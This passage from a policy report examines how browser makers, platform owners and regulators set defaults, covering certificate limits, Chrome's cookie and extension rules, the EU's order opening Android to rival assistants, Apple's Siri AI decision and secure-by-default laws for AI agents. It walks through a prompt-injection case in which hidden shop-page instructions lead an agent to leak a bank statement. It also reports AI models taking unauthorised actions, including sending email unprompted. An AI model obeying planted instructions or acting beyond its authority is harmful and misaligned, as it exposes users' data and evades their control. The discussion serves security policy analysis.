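The other browser makers soon followed. Mozilla's Kathleen Wilson (2020) would have preferred a decision by the Forum, but wrote in *About upcoming limits on trusted certificates* that "the ball is already rolling". In June, Google's *Certificate Lifetimes* announced the same limit for Chrome. Companies that manage Chrome for their staff couldn't switch the limit off, so it was a locked default. It didn't apply to certificates that a company issued for its own internal systems. By 9 July, every certificate authority in Mozilla's program had told Mozilla that it would comply.

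The Forum adopted the limit a week later. Seven issuers that had voted no in 2019, including GoDaddy and GlobalSign, now voted yes. They may have changed their minds, and the ballot contained other changes, but voting no would no longer have let them sell longer-lived certificates. In 2025 nobody voted against Apple's proposal to reduce the limit to 47 days. The limit dropped to 200 days on 15 March 2026, according to Encryption Consulting's *Stronger Security with TLS Certificates in 47-day Validity by 2029*. It will drop to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029.

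This is de facto regulation in the strict sense, because a public website cannot practically depart from it. It was also fairly orderly. Apple gave about six months' notice, existing certificates kept working, and anyone can look up who voted for what and read the objections. Browser makers still set deadlines themselves, and some are shorter. On 3 December 2026, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would stop trusting authorities' keys of a type called P-256, as part of the move to cryptography that can withstand quantum computers. That gave affected websites 102 days to get a new certificate before visitors would see a full-page warning.

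### The cookies that Google couldn't remove alone

Apple doesn't sell certificates, and a shorter limit gave it no obvious advantage over a rival. Google's position was different when it tried to change how Chrome handles third-party cookies.

A cookie is a small piece of text that a website stores in the browser and reads on later visits. A third-party cookie comes from another company with content on the page, often an advertising firm, which can then recognise the same browser on many sites. Safari has blocked these cookies by default since 2020, and Firefox began blocking those from known trackers in 2019. Google announced in January 2020 that Chrome would remove third-party cookies within two years and offer advertisers a set of substitutes called the Privacy Sandbox.

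The UK's Competition and Markets Authority objected because Google also sells advertising. As the CMA (2025) later summarised its concerns, Google could have kept tracking users after its rivals no longer could. Google would also have moved important advertising functions into Chrome, where outsiders couldn't check whether it favoured itself. Users would have had little choice about how Google used their data.

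In February 2022 the CMA accepted legally binding commitments from Google instead of ruling on whether it had broken the law. Google promised to:

- consult other companies openly about the new tools
- involve the CMA and the UK's data protection regulator in their design
- avoid favouring its own advertising business
- limit the data that this business could use once the cookies were gone

Google never removed the cookies. In July 2024 it replaced the plan with a prompt that would let each user decide, and in April 2025 it dropped the prompt too. The CMA released Google from the commitments on 17 October 2025, the same day Google announced that it would retire many of the substitute tools. All 15 organisations that responded to the CMA's consultation had opposed the release, partly because Google might revive the plan. The CMA replied that it had no evidence that Google intended to do so.

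The CMA never ordered Google to keep the cookies, and Google's decision also followed poor test results for the substitutes. The CMA's summary of the tests found that publishers would earn materially less with them. AdExchanger's *The CMA wants updated Privacy Sandbox commitments from Google by next month* reported after the first reversal that the privacy regulator was unhappy with the outcome. Because the cookies stayed, Google's rivals kept a tool they needed, but Chrome still allowed more tracking by default than Safari. The same restriction can be a simple privacy measure in one company's browser and a competition problem in another's.

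### Chrome's rules for extensions

An extension is a small program that adds a function to the browser, such as blocking advertisements. Chrome's older rules let an extension inspect each request a page made and decide whether to block it. Under the newer rules, called Manifest V3, most extensions have to give Chrome a list of blocking rules in advance, and Chrome applies them. Google finished switching off the old system in 2025.

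Google had sound security reasons for Manifest V3. An extension that can intercept every request can also steal passwords or rewrite pages, and Manifest V3 stops extensions from downloading code that Google hasn't reviewed. The design resembles an agent sandbox, in which a developer declares a policy and a separate program enforces it.

A list of rules is less flexible than a program, and the full version of uBlock Origin, a popular ad blocker, no longer works in Chrome. Its developer offers a reduced version instead. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, argued that the privacy gain was small because malicious extensions could still observe requests, though not block them. Critics suspected Google's motives because it earns most of its income from advertising. The evidence doesn't show whether they were right, since ad blockers still work in Chrome and Google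 relaxed some limits on rules after complaints.

Employers can still install extensions with the old blocking method on computers they manage. Ordinary users can't, but they can switch to Firefox, which supports both the old method and the new one.

### How far the comparison holds for agents

That choice of browsers is one reason browser makers' power has stayed tolerable. Someone who leaves Chrome over its extension rules can still visit nearly every website. Agent deployers also have some choice, among sandboxes from Nvidia, Docker, Microsoft and Google. But switching is harder for them, because in TanStack's translated policies a rule written for one harness can be lost on another, whereas a website needs few changes to work in a new browser. The comparison with browsers is weakest for Sentry, which runs only on Nvidia's network chips.

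Competition also didn't protect website owners from Apple's certificate limit, and it might not protect tool developers if the maker of one popular agent demanded a new safeguard.

Public standards for agents are further behind. Nvidia credits "the community" with building the web's trust layer, and bodies such as the World Wide Web Consortium do publish what a page may do and how a browser should treat it. No comparable standard yet defines an agent's permissions across products. The Model Context Protocol leaves consent to each application, and OpenShell, even under a foundation, is a public project rather than a standard that others must follow. The certificate votes suggest what such a standard could realistically achieve. The Forum couldn't stop Apple, but it gave the losing side a place to publish its reasons and made every company's position public.

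Drawing the boundary is a larger problem. A browser can compare two origins without knowing what the user wants, and it gets the same answer every time. An agent's sandbox can compare addresses just as exactly, but the address often doesn't show whether an action is good or bad. An email to the manager and an email to a thief may go through the same mail server. To tell them apart, either the policy has to describe the task, which changes with each job, or a classifier has to guess the user's intention.

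Nvidia has a stronger case when it says safety shouldn't depend on trusting the code. A runtime such as OpenShell already isolates an agent much as a browser isolates a page, and the comparison fits scripts and skills from strangers especially well.

It breaks down once an agent uses a person's accounts. A page is useful with only its own site's data, so the browser can safely refuse it everything else. An assistant is useful largely because it can take information from one site to another. If S is the set of sites where the agent is logged in, then

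data within reach of a page = data(its own origin)

data within reach of the agent = all data(s) for every site s in S

An agent with accounts on five sites can carry data from each site to any of the other four, which makes 20 routes. The same-origin policy stops an ordinary web page from using any of them.

Suppose a person asks an agent to compare prices, and a shop's page contains hidden instructions to copy the person's latest bank statement into a product review. The agent opens the bank's site, reads the statement, returns to the shop and fills in the review form. The same-origin policy doesn't block this because no script has read data across origins. The agent is acting as the user, and browsers have always let users copy from one tab to another. A sandbox around the agent wouldn't block the copying either if it allowed access to both sites.

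Browser makers can adapt the old boundary between origins to AI agents. In December 2025 Google described a design for agents in Chrome that limits each task to relevant origins and distinguishes those the agent may only read from those where it may also act. A shopping task would then exclude the user's bank. But if the user asks the agent to pay a bill that arrived by email, the task needs both the mailbox and the bank, so Chrome needs some way other than the origin to tell a real bill from a forged one.

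## The EU's order to open Android to rival assistants, and Apple's response

Google sets the rules for agents in its own browser and for assistants on Android phones, where it has kept some of the most useful functions for its own assistant, Gemini. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to open these functions to rivals, most of them by August 2027. A month earlier, Apple had responded to the law behind that order by keeping its new assistant off iPhones and iPads in the EU.

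### What Article 6(7) requires

Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies to the operating systems of gatekeepers, the large platform companies that the Commission designates under the act. If a gatekeeper's own services can use a feature of the operating system, other companies must be able to use it too, free of charge and just as effectively. For Windows, fair access meant that a user could grant a rival agent anything they could grant Copilot. On Android, Article 6(7) makes nearly the same condition law:

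G(Gemini) ⊆ G(rival)

The article has an exception that allows a gatekeeper to take measures to stop outside access from compromising the integrity of its operating system, virtual assistant or other features. The measures must be "strictly necessary and proportionate", and the gatekeeper has to justify them. The exception mentions integrity but not privacy or security, so much of the dispute is about what "integrity" covers.

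Google has had to comply with the DMA since March 2024. According to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), rival assistants still had only restricted access to Android in July 2026. The Commission had opened proceedings in January 2026 to specify what Google must do for AI services. The resulting decision binds Google but carries no fine, because it doesn't rule on whether Google broke the law.

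One reason for such an order is that people usually carry only one phone, so a rival assistant has to work on a device that Google or Apple controls (Bruegel, 2026). Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, also prefers rules set in advance to competition cases, which can take a decade to produce a remedy. Google's own case was slow. The Commission decided it in 2018, and the Court of Justice of the EU upheld a fine of about €4.1 billion, partly over contracts for preinstalling apps, on 2 July 2026 (*Google Android*, 2026). A lower court had slightly reduced the Commission's original fine.

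The Commission took less than six months to issue its order on AI assistants. It could move faster partly because it didn't have to prove a violation. Google has since challenged this decision in court too.

### What Google reserved for Gemini

On Android, assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run as ordinary apps in a sandbox. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, three abilities were available almost exclusively to Gemini: starting by voice command, acting in other apps, and understanding what the user is doing. For example, only Google's services could use Computer Control, an Android function that operates an app in a separate virtual window while the user does something else.

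The order covers 11 features in four groups.

| Group | Feature | What an assistant can do with it | Can Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the assistant | Long press on the home button | open on top of whatever is on the screen | no |
| | Wake word | start by voice, even when the display is off | no |
| Context | Live sensor data | use the microphone, camera, screen and speakers in real time | no |
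| | Shared app data | search data that apps store on the phone and choose to share | yes |
| | Context-aware intelligence | make suggestions without being asked, such as showing a flight number during a call | yes |
| Actions | Structured integration | perform tasks that other apps offer, such as sending a message | yes |
| | Screen automation | operate other apps by imitating a person | yes |
| | System integration | change settings, such as brightness or Bluetooth | yes |
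| Resources | Built-in AI models | use the models that come with Android as effectively as Google's services do | no |
| | The developer's own models | install and run them on the phone | no |
| | Background execution | keep working when the user isn't looking at the app | no |

Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis of the decision, counts 12 features because it lists integration with Google's apps separately, whereas the Commission includes access to Gmail, Calendar, Maps and several other Google apps under structured integration.

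Google must provide all this free of charge, on other manufacturers' Android phones as well as its own. When Google adds a function to one of the 11 features, rivals must get it at the same time as Gemini. Google also can't require a rival to be the phone's default assistant to get access.

The order changes what access a user can grant a rival assistant, but not which assistant comes with a new phone. Manufacturers may still preinstall apps, choose the defaults and charge for those positions. Google has paid for such positions in search. A rival with equal access could still lose many users who never look for it.

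### Who certifies an assistant

Google must open six of the features to any app, whatever its purpose, as long as the user consents. Google asked to restrict these too. The Commission refused because rivals would get only the access that Google's own services have, but it left Google free to ask again (Bologa 2026, *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI*).

For the other five, Google may set conditions on privacy, security and integrity, but may not add further commercial conditions. A developer can apply for certification to Google or to an independent certifier, which must decide within four weeks of receiving the application. Bologa notes that Google's own services must meet the same conditions. A user can waive certification for a particular assistant on their own phone.

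An assistant can therefore use a feature if

the user consents AND (the feature is one of the six OR the assistant has a certificate OR the user waives certification)

Google can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant's access to the five restricted features. Wolters Kluwer reports that Google needs "a consistent body of evidence" that the assistant's practices can cause serious and immediate harm to users. In its public explanation, the Commission doesn't address whether a user could waive certification to get around a suspension. If users could, a suspension would protect only those who accept it; otherwise, Google could use one to override a user's choice.

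| Date | What Google must do |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | publish draft terms for certification, so that others can comment |
| 1 May 2027 | publish the final terms and start accepting applications |
| 1 August 2027 at the latest | open the features, in Android 18 |
| 1 August 2028 at the latest | let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once, in Android 19 |

The final order gave Google about half a year longer to comply than the April draft, which had set deadlines in early 2027.

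### A shopping assistant goes through the process

Suppose a startup makes an assistant that reads a person's shopping list and orders the items through a supermarket's app. The assistant needs screen automation, which is one of the restricted features.

1. In February 2027 the startup reads Google's draft terms and objects to any condition that only a large company could meet.
2. On 3 May it applies to an independent certifier, which has until 31 May to decide.
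3. The assistant passes, but it has to wait for Android 18, which may not arrive until 1 August.
4. A customer installs the assistant, consents to screen automation and asks for the week's groceries. The assistant opens the shopping list in a separate window, then opens the supermarket's app and orders each item.
5. In November a malicious product page tricks the assistant into sending some customers' orders to a stranger. Google suspends its access to the restricted features, and the startup appeals to a body that Google has appointed.

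If the certifier had rejected the application, the startup could have appealed or asked its customers to waive certification. Without certification or a waiver, customers could start the assistant by voice and it could view their screens live as they shopped, but it couldn't place their orders.

The supermarket has less say than the customer over screen automation. Structured integration covers only the tasks that an app's developer has chosen to offer to assistants, whereas the Commission's description of screen automation mentions only the user's consent. A supermarket that earns money from advertising in its app may not want customers who never see the ads. The Commission expects app developers to gain from the extra business that assistants bring, but a little-known small shop is more likely to gain than the market leader.

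It is also unclear what Google would have to prove to justify the suspension in the fifth step. Google is allowed to act against "practices" that can harm users, but falling for a trick isn't obviously one. The startup could reasonably argue that Gemini might have fallen for the same trick.

### Google's security warnings

Two of Google's Android security executives, Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), make the company's main objections in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*. They warn that an unvetted app could get continuous, hidden access to the microphone, camera and screen, which is exactly what malware makers want. The Commission answers that rivals get this access under the same consent and awareness rules as Google, so their access should be no more hidden than Gemini's.

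Google has the stronger argument here, because Cao and colleagues found that people tend to accept even permission requests that surprise them. Bologa adds that a person may understand why an assistant needs to hear a conversation but be unable to judge whether it will keep the recording safe. An assistant may need a certificate to change the screen's brightness but doesn't need one to listen to the room, which seems hard to justify.

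Kleidermacher and Liderman call loopholes such as the user's right to waive certification "a gift to scammers", who are good at talking people into changing their settings. This is plausible because spyware makers have exploited gaps in Android's permission rules before. A waiting period or a clear warning before the waiver takes effect might stop a phone scammer, but the order forbids Google from adding unnecessary friction, so rivals are likely to contest any such step.

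They also object that independent certifiers could approve an assistant without oversight by Google or the phone's maker. Wolters Kluwer says Google approves the certifiers and can revoke certificates. Both accounts can be true if Google chooses the certifiers but doesn't review each decision. In that case, Google couldn't veto an assistant before it gets access, but the risk is smaller than the objection suggests.

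The evidence in the post is uneven. Most of its figures, such as $442 billion in losses from scams in one year, concern fraud in general and don't show how much rival assistants would add to it. Twelve outside experts signed the post to support consulting cybersecurity specialists, but they may not endorse every claim in it. Several work for product testing or certification companies, which could gain business from a strict scheme. One of the strongest quotations, which calls the measures dangerous for everyone's security, is about the April draft.

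Hidden instructions can take over an agent, but Gemini faces this danger too. Google argues that outside developers don't have the same incentive as Android's makers to protect the device. Yet Google also says in its post that phone manufacturers already build in assistants from outside developers they have vetted. Outside assistants can therefore have deeper access without ruining Android's security, at least when someone checks them first. Google wants to keep that check for itself and the manufacturers, while the Commission wants users to be able to choose an assistant that neither Google nor the manufacturers have picked.

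### Whether certification hands control back to Google

Wolters Kluwer makes the opposite criticism, that the order leaves Google too much control over the five restricted features. These features matter most to competition because an assistant uses them to learn about the user's affairs and act on them. The Commission gave Google back some of the control that its draft had taken away by letting the company write the conditions, approve the certifiers and appoint the appeals body.

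The analysis also finds a contradiction with the Commission's March 2025 decision on Apple, which concerned access to iPhone features for devices such as headphones and watches. In that decision, the Commission wrote that a gatekeeper must not have discretion over which companies benefit from Article 6(7). It said lawmakers had considered cybersecurity and data protection as grounds for refusing access but allowed only integrity. It also rejected trust as a criterion, because nobody outside the gatekeeper can verify it.

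Google may now require an assistant to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks" and its developer to keep up with new weaknesses in AI. Such conditions are hard to distinguish from a judgment about whom Google trusts. They are also hard to test, because no program can measure whether hardening is "adequate" in the way that OpenShell's prover can compare two sandbox policies.

Wolters Kluwer thinks the most likely explanation is that the Commission considers AI agents riskier than headphones. That would be a sensible reason, since an agent could move money out of a user's bank account and a headset can't. It also fits the wording of the exception, because an agent that operates other apps and changes system settings can plausibly affect the phone's integrity. But the law is the same in both cases, so the Commission should explain why it now interprets the exception more generously.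 When Wolters Kluwer published its analysis on 22 July, the Commission had released the measures but not its full reasoning.

Changes to how outsiders can monitor Google may matter as much as certification. The April draft required Google to produce public versions of a series of progress reports. The final order automatically requires one only for the last report on each feature, and for the others only if the Commission asks. The draft also told Google to open particular programming interfaces (APIs) to rivals, while the final order requires, for wake words for example, only that rivals be able to register one. A rival can check a documented API by calling it and comparing the result with the documentation. Checking whether a wake word works as well for ChatGPT as for Gemini takes much more testing, most of which will fall to the Commission.

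Several parts of the scheme do limit Google's discretion. Google has to decide within four weeks, a developer can go to another certifier, and a condition that is too strict for rivals would in principle exclude Gemini too. The strongest limit is that users can waive certification, so Google can't completely shut out an assistant that its customers want. But Google will presumably design the screen on which people waive certification, and Apple's tracking prompt showed how much a platform can influence people's choices through the wording and the order of the buttons.

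ITIF (2026), an American technology policy think tank, objects to the approach as a whole. In comments on the draft, it called the general measures "de facto public utility regulation" and predicted that they would discourage innovation on Android. This prediction has some merit, since the rule on new functions stops Google from developing an operating system feature and giving Gemini exclusive use of it for a year. Google would still keep any advantage it gained by making Gemini a better assistant, and the DMA is supposed to encourage that kind of competition.

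### How to test both sides' claims

A company that profits from a closed system has a reason to exaggerate the dangers of an open one, but the dangers may still be real. Bologa therefore proposes that regulators test the company's security objections in a way that could prove them right or wrong, and examine the protections on its own assistant at the same time.

Bologa's example is an assistant that has to rearrange a meeting. A tester would send it a malicious invitation, try to get it to pass data to a service the user hasn't approved, and withdraw its permission to use the calendar halfway through. The certifiers and the Commission would see which protections worked. Testers would run the same tests on Gemini wherever it has comparable abilities. If Gemini failed as often as its rivals, Google could hardly argue that its own vetting reduces such failures. The Commission would have grounds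 to reconsider the six open features if rivals failed far more often.

Recent incidents suggest that assistants would fail some of these tests. Bologa cites a researcher's report in *Nature* that ChatGPT sent emails from the researcher's account after being told only to "continue". The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by AI models on the live internet during cybersecurity tests, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Protections were deliberately weakened for those tests, so the results are weak evidence of how ordinary assistants on phones would behave.

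Opening Android to rival assistants can also improve privacy. Someone who distrusts Google's handling of data could switch to an assistant that works entirely on the device, but only if that assistant can reach the same calendar and apps. It is uncertain whether people would choose on that basis, and a rival could collect more data than Google does. Testing how well an assistant resists attacks wouldn't show whether it collects too much data, because a company can collect too much and still guard it carefully.

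### What Google's appeal covers

On the same day as the Android order, the Commission also ordered Google, under Article 6(11) of the DMA, to share anonymised search data with rival search engines and chatbots. Google has challenged both orders. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, lists the Android case as T-639/26, filed at the EU's General Court on 28 September 2026. Google is asking the court to annul all or part of the decision. Google's competition director, Oliver Bethell, says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data* that the two decisions would expose people's search histories and weaken important protections on Android.

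Google has been more cautious about asking the court to suspend the orders while the cases are pending. Its spokesperson justified the request for interim measures by citing the risk to privacy "in 6(11)", the order on search data, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). A challenge in the EU's courts doesn't automatically suspend a decision, so the Android deadlines still apply and the draft terms are due in February.

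Such cases often take years, so rivals could be using the features for some time before the court rules. A developer who builds a product on those features takes the risk that Google wins.

### Apple keeps Siri AI off EU iPhones

On 8 June 2026 Apple announced that Siri AI, the new version of its assistant, would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU with iOS 27 and iPadOS 27. Europeans would still get it on Macs and the Vision Pro headset, as Il Sole 24 Ore reported. The Commission has designated the iPhone's and iPad's operating systems under the DMA, but not the Mac's.

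Apple (2026) said the DMA would force it to give other companies' assistants sweeping access to people's data and apps. It proposed a "Trusted System Agent", a layer of software between an outside assistant and the phone that would let rivals safely use the same features as Siri AI. Apple wanted to launch Siri AI at once and phase in this layer over 18 months. It said the Commission had refused this and every other proposal it made.

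The Commission described the same plan as a request for an exemption. In a statement reproduced on the technology blog Daring Fireball (Gruber, 2026), Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that nothing in the DMA stops Apple from launching new features, and that Apple alone had decided to withhold this one. He said an 18-month exemption was "not an option" because Siri AI would have had no rival with comparable access during that time. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, Regnier also said that Apple had failed to develop a solution that met the EU's privacy and security standards.

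These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The Commission is right that the DMA doesn't ban Siri AI, but the law does ban the launch Apple wanted, in which its own assistant came first and others followed. Whether Apple needed 18 months is an engineering question, and outsiders have little evidence to judge it. *DMA compliance assessment of Apple's "Siri AI"* records that the Commission's competition department refused a request for the Commission's correspondence and meeting notes on the Trusted System Agent.

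Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* finds Apple's security argument a little hollow, because Siri AI is launching on the Mac, where other companies' programs already face fewer restrictions. The comparison is fair but not decisive, because people expect a phone to be more tightly controlled than a computer, and many carry their bank, messages and location on it. The Mac launch still suggests that Apple objects mainly to sharing access, not to the risks of Siri AI itself.

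Apple (2026) also responded to the April draft in Google's case. It warned that voice activation could record people by accident and that the measures on data and actions would create unjustifiable risks. It also said the measures would conflict with EU cybersecurity regulations. Apple has a stake in the outcome because Article 6(7) also applies to the iPhone.

Talks haven't produced a public settlement. Apple's Tim Cook and the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, held a video call on 30 June. *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the call as constructive, but Siri AI stayed blocked. According to *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026), the Commission published answers to common questions in August that contradicted Apple's version of events. By then, about nine months had passed since Apple first raised its proposed fix, and it still hadn't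 announced a date for Siri AI on EU iPhones and iPads.

### What a regulator can change about a default

The two episodes show that the effect of an equal-access rule depends heavily on what a platform can do instead of opening access to rivals. As with Microsoft's promise about security software, a company can satisfy such a rule by withholding access from its own product, and Apple did. Siri AI and its rivals now have equal access on EU iPhones only because none of them has the new functions, and users have less choice of assistant than the EU intended.

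Google could try something similar. Daring Fireball's *Guidance to Google for AI Interoperability on Android* (2026) says Google might reduce Gemini to an ordinary app in the EU, and predicts that future features will arrive there late or never. Google would find this harder than Apple did, because people already use these functions and would notice losing them. Phone manufacturers could also offer the lost functions through another company's assistant.

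Timing also seems to have helped Google. It had already given Gemini these functions when the Commission acted, and it may keep them exclusive for another year while it builds access for others, or two years for simultaneous wake words. Apple asked before launching and would have had to provide equal access from the first day. The Commission can defend this difference in treatment, since Google could not have carried out an immediate order, whereas Apple could wait to launch. But the difference gives platforms some reason to launch first and negotiate afterwards, at the risk of a fine.

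Even when a platform complies, the regulator sets only some of the defaults. The Commission decided which functions Google must open, but Google will draft the conditions for five of them, and phone manufacturers will still choose which assistant comes on a new phone. Rival developers have gained ways to contest Google's decisions, including a public consultation, independent certifiers and an appeals body. The tool developers and website owners affected by OpenClaw's changes or Apple's certificate limit had fewer ways to contest those decisions. Users have gained a right to consent and a right to waive, but both work only if users understand what an assistant will do with the access.

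Authorities outside the EU have taken related steps, though these mostly concern smartphones in general rather than AI assistants. Japan's smartphone law, in full effect since December 2025, requires Apple and Google to let other developers use operating system functions as effectively as they do themselves, with exceptions for security and privacy. In October 2025, Britain's CMA gave both companies' mobile platforms a special status, which lets the regulator impose similar requirements. In the United States, Judge Mehta's 2025 remedies in the search case bar Google from exclusive contracts to distribute the Gemini app, but they don't require it to open Android's functions to other assistants. None of the three measures specifies, feature by feature, what a rival agent must be able to do.

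## Laws that require secure defaults, and how a vendor's default can become the norm

The EU's order on Android gives rival assistants the same access as Gemini, but that access can still be unsafe for all of them to have. A separate group of laws regulates how secure a product must be before its owner changes any settings. The simplest of them concern passwords. A factory password is much like a default permission, since it lets in anyone who knows it until the owner changes it.

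### What the password laws changed

In 2016, malware called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and video recorders by trying about 60 common factory logins. Its operators used the devices to knock large websites offline. Owners often noticed nothing, so they had little reason to change the password or to pay more for a safer device.

California's 2018 law on connected devices took effect in January 2020. A device that people can log in to from outside its local network meets the law's standard if it has a unique password or makes the user set a new one before first use. The UK has banned universal default passwords in consumer devices since 29 April 2024, with fines of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. It also bans unique passwords that are easy to guess, such as ones that count up from one device to the next.

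Some manufacturers changed their products in response. Supermicro, which makes servers, began giving each one its own management password in 2020 and cited California's law. In April 2022 Raspberry Pi, which makes small, cheap computers, removed the default user account from its operating system and cited new legislation in several countries. Both companies sell worldwide, and shipping one version everywhere is simpler, so a law in one state can change a default far outside it. Mirai had also given manufacturers reasons to act apart from the laws. These examples don't show that break-ins became rarer, and devices sold earlier kept their old passwords.

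Neither law does much to secure AI agents. California's doesn't make device makers responsible for independent software that a user adds, and the UK's exempts most laptops and desktop computers. Password rules are also unusually easy to check. If one factory password opens two cameras, the maker has broken the rule. An agent's permissions can't be checked so simply, because the right setting depends on the job.

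### The EU's duty to ship secure defaults

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies much more broadly, to almost any hardware or software that connects to a device or network. Its Annex I, reprinted in *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements* (2025), requires products to come "with a secure by default configuration". A maker and a business customer can agree otherwise only for a custom-made product. Users must also be able to reset the product to its original state.

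The annex ties this duty to the maker's own risk assessment and doesn't define a secure default. So the maker initially decides whether an agent should start in a sandbox, though national authorities can disagree later. Makers that break the rule risk fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

The act, as adopted in 2024, applies in stages:

- Since 11 June 2026, its rules on the bodies that assess products have applied.
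- Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents.
- From 11 December 2027, the remaining duties apply, including the one on defaults.

Agent makers have about a year left before the duty on defaults applies. Products already on the market by then are exempt unless their makers substantially modify them, but few agents go long without major changes.

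The act has no category for agents, but it covers software that a company supplies commercially, even free of charge. Harnesses that people install, such as Claude Code and Codex, almost certainly qualify. The AI model that a harness calls over the internet can count as part of the product if the harness needs the model to work and the same company is responsible for both. It is less clear whether the act covers an agent that runs only on its maker's servers, such as the Copilot cloud agent, because the act mostly leaves pure online services to other laws.

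Runtimes may face stricter checks because the act lists container runtimes and hypervisors, which run virtual machines, among the "important" products that usually need an outside assessment. Docker's sandboxes seem to fall into these categories. It is less clear whether OpenShell does, because Docker or a similar tool creates the sandbox and OpenShell adds the policy. Makers of open-source products on the list can assess their own products if they publish the technical documentation.

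If authorities interpret the duty strictly, some current defaults will be hard to defend. By default, OpenClaw runs commands on the owner's computer without a sandbox and without asking for approval. The act also requires automatic security updates to be on by default where suitable, and OpenClaw's updater is off by default. But the act might not apply to OpenClaw in full, because its requirements are lighter for open-source projects than for commercial products.

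The act defines an open-source steward as an organisation that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use but isn't its manufacturer. The foundation that now hosts OpenShell probably qualifies. A steward must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with authorities and report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that it takes part in development. It doesn't have to guarantee a secure default, and authorities can't fine it. Volunteers who make no commercial use of their software have no duties under the act.

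The lighter regime makes sense because the full duties could force small projects to shut down. A company that builds OpenShell into a product it sells becomes that product's manufacturer and is responsible for the whole configuration, including the parts it got free. But a deployer who downloads an agent or sandbox directly from a foundation gets the default that the project's maintainers chose, and may have no manufacturer to hold responsible.

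### What official guidance recommends for agents

Governments have so far relied mainly on voluntary guidance for agents. In the United States, most of it comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) has three parts: guidelines to inform industry-led standards, support for open protocols, and research on security and identity. The initiative itself sets no permissions.

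NIST also asked for public comments on agent security in January 2026. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement that familiar security principles still apply but need adapting. One is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how to apply least privilege to an agent when nobody can fully predict what access it will need. They plan to publish a guide with worked examples from NIST's laboratories.

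In August, NIST gave more practical advice in *Back to the Future*, which warns companies against letting an agent run under an employee's own account, because the agent then has all the employee's access and its actions look like the employee's. Booth (2026) continued the series in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

The broadest guidance came on 1 May, when CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, published joint advice with agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), led by the Australian agency, tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, but many deployers already use them well beyond those limits.

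NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* in October 2026. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though it may also apply to deployers. Its full title refers to "super intelligence" because an executive order of 29 September required federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence".

| Guidance | Least privilege | Sandboxing | Vendors' designs |
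|---|---|---|---|
| Booth and colleagues, February | an open question for agents | not covered | considers the Model Context Protocol; plans to use commercial products |
| ASD's ACSC and partners, May | the minimum for each task, never broad or unrestricted access | isolate agents, and limit their actions, for example with a sandbox | recommends none |
| NIST, August | narrow permissions that match the business need | a hardened harness for local agents, or a sandbox such as a tightly controlled container | links to one example of a harness |
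| NIST, NSA and CISA, October | only what the task needs | single-use machines, a strict list of allowed addresses and a monitored gateway | none in its technical controls |

The October advice closely resembles what OpenShell and Docker already do. Security engineers used default-deny networks long before there were agents, so the resemblance isn't evidence of borrowing. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol is a clearer case of a company's design entering official work. Booth and colleagues list the protocol beside older open standards and say that naming a product doesn't mean endorsing it.

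Some defaults match the joint guidance better than others. The agencies recommend human approval before actions such as sending data out of a network, and Codex on a user's computer prompts for approval before it goes online. The agencies also want systems to fail safely, but by default Claude Code doesn't do so if its optional sandbox can't start.

Auto mode is harder to judge because the agencies' guidance can be cited both for and against it. The agencies say that designers or operators, not the AI system, should decide when an action needs human approval, and in auto mode a classifier makes many of those decisions. But the agencies also recommend a second agent that checks new tasks against a policy before they run, which is close to what the classifier does.

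The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity, but it has no separate rules for agents and doesn't prescribe a sandbox. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies responsible for the detailed standards, missed their original deadline in 2025. ETSI, which writes European telecommunications standards, has published baseline security requirements for AI systems in general. These requirements grew out of a British code of practice that supports least privilege, meaning that an AI system should get only the permissions on other systems that it needs to work. The code leaves the choice of sandbox open.

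### How voluntary settings become binding

Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) argue in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a review for the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, that voluntary frameworks rarely stay voluntary in practice. They expect courts, government buyers and insurers to adopt whatever NIST publishes. They cite no case in which this has happened with agents, but there are precedents for all three elsewhere in computer security.

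In 2018 Britain published a voluntary code for makers of connected devices, and its first rule was to avoid default passwords. ETSI then turned the code into a standard. Under the UK's 2024 rules, a maker that follows the standard's password provisions counts as complying with the law.

The Cyber Resilience Act works in a similar way. Authorities will presume that a product complies if it follows a European standard that the Commission has accepted for this purpose. Makers may use another design, but they have to prove that it is good enough. They will usually choose the standard design if

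cost of own design + cost of proving it safe > cost of standard design

A small firm may therefore follow the standard even if its own design is slightly cheaper and just as secure.

The European Commission can refuse to accept part of a standard. In January 2025 it accepted new security standards for radio equipment but withheld the presumption of conformity from products that let users choose not to set a password. A regulator could do the same with an agent standard that let users run agents without a sandbox.

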